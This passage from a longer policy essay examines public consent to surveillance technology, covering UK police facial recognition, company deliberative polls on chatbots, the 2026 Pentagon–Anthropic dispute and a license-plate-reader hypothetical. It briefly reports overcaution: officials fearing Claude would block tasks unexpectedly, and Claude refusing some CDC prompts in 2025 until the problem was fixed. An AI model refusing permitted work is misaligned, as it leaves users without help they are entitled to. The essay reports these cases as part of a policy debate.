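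He then said the government had not explained how to judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, who would decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable, or how anyone would enforce the code for businesses. It also had not settled which safeguards would go into the act and which into the code. That choice affects whether consent lasts, because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an act. Webster also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff.

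### What inspectors found about the most accepted use

The public had been most accepting of retrospective searches, which 97 percent found at least sometimes acceptable. Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 percent of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. That percentage does not measure how often a match was the right person. The search figures come from a November 2026 inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) on the blog of CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software.

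The inspectors found that some officers had relied on a possible match without making enough other checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. The software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

The findings undercut an assurance in the Home Office's earlier *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, where the department wrote that policing was confident its training and procedures protected the public from bias in the software used for retrospective searches. The department asked the inspectorate to check. Those procedures depend on officers treating a match as a lead, and the inspectors found cases where officers had not done so. The Home Office says a replacement it has tested is accurate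 and free of bias, and that forces can introduce it from 2027.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias. The ICO then audited five forces, and *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that their retrospective use complied less well than their live use. The public, however, had ranked retrospective use above live use. People seem to have judged each use by how intrusive it sounds, which is reasonable, but they had no way to judge how carefully police carry it out.

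The inspectorate bears some responsibility for the growth in searches. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and recommended that they check the images from every investigation against the databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). It examined how well the checks worked after it had called for more searches.

Respondents to the survey read that police would compare a suspect's picture with "a police database of images". The consultation paper describes these as custody images of people police have previously arrested. Some of those people may never have been convicted. Respondents did not read that some of the images should no longer be there, or that some officers would skip the follow-up checks, so the 97 percent accepted a version of the practice in which police followed the rules.

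When Webster made his statement, the government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The code for police will come even later, because the watchdog that is to help write it does not exist yet. That leaves time to ask the public again, with better information than anyone had in January 2025. The government could give a random sample of people the inspectors' report and the Croydon results, then ask them who may go on a watchlist and where police may put the cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal objected that officers were deciding both for themselves.

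## Company forums, government contracts and consent to general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is harder to describe in a public consultation than facial recognition, which the British government could explain in a paragraph. People can use the same model to write an essay, check computer code or search a stranger's records for patterns, so any agency that buys one has a dual-use tool. So far the companies that develop these models have done most of the consulting, mainly about how a chatbot should treat its user. Companies and governments have set the terms for government use in private contracts, and a dispute over one of them became public in 2026.

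### What companies have asked the public

Meta has run the largest exercises, all of them deliberative polls. One, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. A second, held in 2023 on AI chatbots, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL, which houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants met online in 166 small groups, and each country had a control group. The American sample of 393 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points on an evenly split question.

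Participants discussed which sources a chatbot should draw on, whether it should use past conversations or a person's online activity to tailor its answers, how human it should seem, and whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships. Afterward, participants viewed AI more positively, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of AI users and non-users moved closer together. Stanford's announcement of the results mentions no product or rule that Meta changed because of them.

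In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried something more direct. They asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The organizers kept statements that had support across different groups of voters, which left out divisive questions such as whether an AI should put individual liberty or the common good first.

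About half of the public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's report on the experiment, compares two models the company trained, one on each list. They did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic did not release that model, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude's constitution.

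OpenAI followed in August 2025 with *Collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked alternative answers to contentious prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI made some changes to the document and decided against others.

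These exercises affected the companies' rules more than the comments on body scanners affected practice at the checkpoint. Still, the company chose the questions each time and decided which answers to use. Participants also spoke mostly as users, who can switch to another chatbot if they dislike the result. A person whose travel records a government analyzes with the same model has no such choice. None of the six chatbot topics at Meta's forum concerned government use.

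Opinions about AI may also be less settled than opinions about politics. In the chatbot experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, individual answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10 on the Meta forum's questions, and by 0.94 points on questions about taxes, voting and energy. Some of that movement occurs because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice, but the difference suggests that a company or government should not rely for long on one measurement of public opinion about AI.

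### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

Anthropic later sued the government, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

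At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work after an 18-month vetting process, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

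Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can automatically combine them into a full picture of any person's life, for millions of people. Anthropic supported foreign intelligence work but thought using AI this way on Americans was incompatible with democratic values.

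Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The two sides probably meant different things by "mass surveillance". If it means intercepting calls without a warrant, it is largely illegal already, and the clause would have changed little for the Pentagon. If it includes analyzing records that the government has lawfully bought, the clause would have banned something the law allows.

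A senior official raised a more practical objection in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official argued that both categories had considerable gray areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude block a task unexpectedly.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The law Hegseth later cited in his letter defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage a military system through its suppliers. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Amodei pointed out that the two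 threats contradicted each other.

Anthropic did not agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon confirmed that it had formally notified Anthropic of the designation, the Associated Press reported (Toropin, 2026). A day earlier, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the negotiations and written the memo justifying the designation, had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

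### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, wording that appeared to allow monitoring with constraints.

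On 2 March, two days after publishing the terms, OpenAI announced new wording that ruled out deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Axios attributed the change to widespread backlash and reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed it. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

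The terms of OpenAI's contract changed quickly, whereas TSA took nearly five years to publish a rule on body scanners after a court told it to consult the public. But the people who complained about the contract did not choose the new terms and had no say over whether they were enough. Tech Policy Press asked how a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance would apply to Americans whose information an agency collects incidentally in a large dataset. For example, an analyst looking for a foreign agent might load ten million purchased location records, and the model would process millions of Americans' movements without anyone intending to monitor them.

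OpenAI argues that the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes in the law could not loosen its limits. If the full contract works that way, it protects against one kind of function creep. But the published passages give a date only for the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. They cite the surveillance statutes by name alone, which lawyers would often read as including later amendments.

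The two companies also differ in how well they could detect a breach. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or switch off a model once it was in use. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, controls its own safety software and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. That gives it a better chance of noticing misuse, but the public still depends on the company to report on a paying customer.

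The Pentagon also plans a working group on new AI abilities and privacy, made up of leaders of the AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operations staff. OpenAI's description of the group includes no members from the public, Congress or civil liberties groups.

### Who should set the limit

Hegseth argued against Anthropic partly on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting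 in December 2025 that officials could phone the company for permission to make an exception, and a commander would have reason to worry about that arrangement.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

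Thayer and Hegseth are right that a company's terms of service are not public consent. Nobody elected Anthropic's leaders, and they can change the terms at any time. In these negotiations they gave up most of their other restrictions without asking anyone outside the company. But an "all lawful uses" standard isn't good evidence of consent either. The main surveillance laws in OpenAI's contract date from 1947 and 1978, when no agency could have analyzed purchased records on this scale. Congress has amended them since, but if Amodei is right that they still don't cover the practice, the absence of a ban doesn't show that voters or their representatives agreed to it.

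The courts have not settled this question, which was not for them to decide. Because Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled on TSA's body scanners, reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. That worry is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, because the model's training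 may still lead it to refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling also remained in effect. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably do so, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case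 Next?*, 2026).

The judges will rule on whether the government may exclude a supplier and whether it did so to punish speech. Congress could decide the surveillance question. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends setting limits in the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. Before voting, members could find out what informed Americans think. The central question is whether the military may use AI to analyze purchased records about Americans without a warrant. An organizer could explain it in a weekend without revealing any secret operation, and the question is the same whichever company supplies the model.

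Nobody asked the public while the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating. Stanford's poll on AI laws in October 2025 had left out generative AI.

### A hypothetical: plate readers with a language model

The same problem could arise in any town that already has cameras. Suppose a town approves 50 license plate readers after a public hearing, with a policy that lets police store records for 30 days and search them in criminal cases. Two years later, the supplier offers a language model that answers questions about the stored data in ordinary English. The town adds no cameras and keeps the 30-day limit.

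If each camera in the city reads as many plates as Oakland's, about 6,000 a day, the database holds some nine million records at any time. Officers typically used the old system to look up where a particular car had been, but with the language model they could start with a place or a pattern and ask for matching cars. They could ask which vehicles were near the courthouse during the protest and also near the union office that week, or which cars stop outside the mosque every Friday. A skilled analyst with database tools could already have answered some of these questions, but it would have taken time and somebody would have had to assign the work. If the model could also search vehicle registrations, it could add the owners' names.

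Detectives would benefit too. If a witness remembered a dark van with a ladder heading north after midnight, police could search for that description. A typed question would also leave a better record than the single words officers in one Missouri city used to explain most of their searches, because an auditor could read what the officer wanted to know.

However, broad questions would produce many wrong answers. Suppose police ask which local cars have travel patterns typical of people selling stolen goods, and 100 of the area's 100,000 cars belong to such people. If the model flags 90 of those and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the rest, it returns 1,089 cars, 999 of which have innocent owners. An officer who knows that the model is right about 99 percent of cars may not realize that more than nine in ten of its suspects are innocent.

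Oakland's surveillance ordinance would probably require a new review before police used a language model to pick out suspicious travel patterns in license plate data. City staff must get the council's approval before they use an existing surveillance technology, or the information it provides, for a purpose or in a manner the council has not approved. Police could argue that their purpose, solving crimes, had not changed, but they would find it much harder to argue that searching for suspicious patterns is the same manner of use as looking up a plate. The ordinance also defines surveillance technology broadly enough to include software that analyzes location data linked to individuals, so the language model would seem to need its own approval.

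The city might still never hold the review. If the supplier added the question box in a routine software update, no purchase or new contract would alert the council. The police would have to decide that the update counted as a change and report it. The public learned of San Diego's deal for Nova, the police search software, from the press. Even if the police reported a similar tool, it might be exempt from review under San Diego's exemptions for databases.

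Residents' objections to plate readers so far have mostly concerned who can obtain the data. In March 2026 an advisory body in Berkeley, which has 52 of the cameras, voted 11–1 with two abstentions to recommend canceling the city's contract with Flock. The city's Peace and Justice Commission argued in *Social Justice Implications of contracts with the Immigration Data Broker, Flock Safety* (2026) that even if police promised not to share data, they would still have to obey a subpoena, possibly a secret one. The commission did not discuss what software might do with the records. A language model would make the sharing the commission feared more serious, because an outside agency that got access for a day could learn in minutes what once took weeks to work out.

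If the council did review the model, it could set a fairly clear rule that officers may ask about a particular vehicle in a particular case, but not for a list of people based on where they worship, protest or get medical care. Software can't enforce this rule perfectly because officers can rephrase their questions, so auditors would have to read a sample of the questions. Before the vote, members of the city's oversight board could type their own questions into a test version loaded with invented records, and would probably learn more from that than from a written impact report.

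### Why each method struggles with general-purpose AI

A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll depends on its briefing, and nobody can brief people on every use of a general-purpose model. Meta's forum needed more than 30 proposals to cover chatbots alone. Organizers could instead ask participants what a government must never do with AI, which would produce a list of prohibitions like Anthropic's two exceptions. Such a list is short enough to discuss, but it permits every use nobody thought of. A list of approved uses avoids this problem but tends to grow. Oakland's list of reasons for searching license plate data reached 33 categories.

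An AI system's abilities can also change after the public has approved it. A deployed Claude model stays the same until Anthropic replaces it with a newly trained one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so an oversight board could review each new model if it received the test results. The board would also need to know about new data sources or software connected to a model, since these can change what it can do just as much.

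Companies release new models much faster than most consultations finish. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon designated the company a risk. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model around the same time. San Diego's first review under its ordinance took nearly eight months, and CBP's final rule on facial recognition came almost five years after its proposal. A federal agency that published a description of a particular model for comment would probably have replaced the model by the time it responded to the comments.

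An agency can't publish a classified use of AI in the *Federal Register* or describe it to a panel of residents, but it can publish the rules that govern secret uses, as OpenAI did with part of its contract. The public can agree to those rules, but someone with a security clearance who answers to neither the agency nor the company has to check that officials follow them. Congressional committees and inspectors general already do this for other secret programs, and they could report publicly how often they found breaches without describing the operations.

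Consent to general-purpose AI also involves at least two organizations. A developer such as Meta can ask people how a model should behave but has limited control over what a police force does with it, while an oversight board such as Oakland's can recommend limits on the police but has no influence over the next version of the model. Other organizations may also be involved between the developer and the agency using the model. Claude, for example, reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and defense contractors had also built it into their own products.

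Because of this division, a promise from one company is a weak protection. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns. Even if a company held an excellent public deliberation and adopted every recommendation, an agency that disliked the result could buy a different model. Limits on official uses therefore have to bind the agency, whichever model it uses. A surveillance ordinance binds a city's agencies in this way, and an act of Congress could bind the military.

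### Asking more people with the help of AI

Some researchers think AI could make it possible to consult many more people, more often. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between the depth of an assembly and the openness of a comment period. Language models can summarize thousands of long answers, translate them, and explain technical documents to participants as they talk. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed land-use plan. Few local governments could have afforded to pay staff to read and classify them all.

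The speed would be useful for a fast-changing technology. A city could ask several hundred residents about a software update within weeks. If the organizers kept the same panel, they could also check a year later whether its members still approved, which the Norwegian poll on AI could not do.

Weinberg also sets out the objections. Summaries tend to drop unusual views. If 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighborhood, the software may fold their concern into a general heading about community impact. This is particularly harmful with surveillance, where a heavily watched minority may have the strongest objections. A system that ranks comments by the reactions they get may favor angry ones over careful ones. If software gives participants different background material according to their education, people in the same discussion may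 be working from different facts.

Participants also can't easily check the result. Weinberg proposes showing each of them how the system classified what they wrote, so they can correct any errors. He also wants independent tests of whether the software preserves minority views as well as human readers do, and would bar software that fails. There is no recognized international standard for such tools, and public bodies often lack the staff to examine what they buy.

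Using AI to consult people about AI creates a further conflict of interest. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models' influence resembled that of deliberative polls, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers do not want developers to train models to match the polls, because a model could reach the same result through a different and less healthy kind of influence. An organizer asking whether police should use a company's model should avoid using that model to explain the issue. If AI summarizes the public comments, the organizer could have people check the summary against a random sample of the originals.

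More participants would not resolve Lafont's objection that outsiders have no reason to accept a panel's verdict as their own, though they might weaken it a little, since more residents would have taken part or would know somebody who had. Nor would they give the verdict more force, because a council that has no duty to reply to 85 people can also ignore 10,000, though perhaps with more political damage. Weinberg acknowledges that institutions often respond to public input unclearly or not at all, and suggests public records that trace what happened to each recommendation.

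### Whether safety testing can replace consent

In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models. Such testing would help public deliberation as well as safety. British survey respondents judged police facial recognition before the government published the latest tests for bias, and people who commented on body scanners did not know how reliably the scanners found bombs. If outside testers published what a model can do before an agency adopted it, an assembly could start from their findings instead of relying on the seller or the buyer.

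Testing can't decide whether people accept a use. Anthropic defended limits on two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It objected to the weapons mainly because today's models are not reliable enough, an objection that better test results could answer. It also conceded that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. It objected to mass surveillance mainly as incompatible with democratic values, and a more capable model makes that problem worse. Most members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council took a similar view of a facial recognition system that never made mistakes.

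Officials could use testing as a substitute for public consent. A police chief could tell a council that independent experts had assessed a model and found its risks acceptable, just as Oakland's police can now cite the privacy commission's favorable finding. But the experts might have tested whether the model helps people build weapons or attack computer networks, and not what it could do with residents' travel records, so a model that passed could still be an excellent surveillance tool.

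To prevent this, the law could require testers to measure a model's surveillance abilities directly. They could give the model a large set of invented location, purchase and browsing records, ask it to build profiles of particular people, and report how complete and accurate the profiles were and how much they cost to produce. The results would not reveal any secret operation. A legislature could publish them with the legal rules on purchased data, present both to a representative group of citizens, and commit in advance to answering the group's recommendations before voting.
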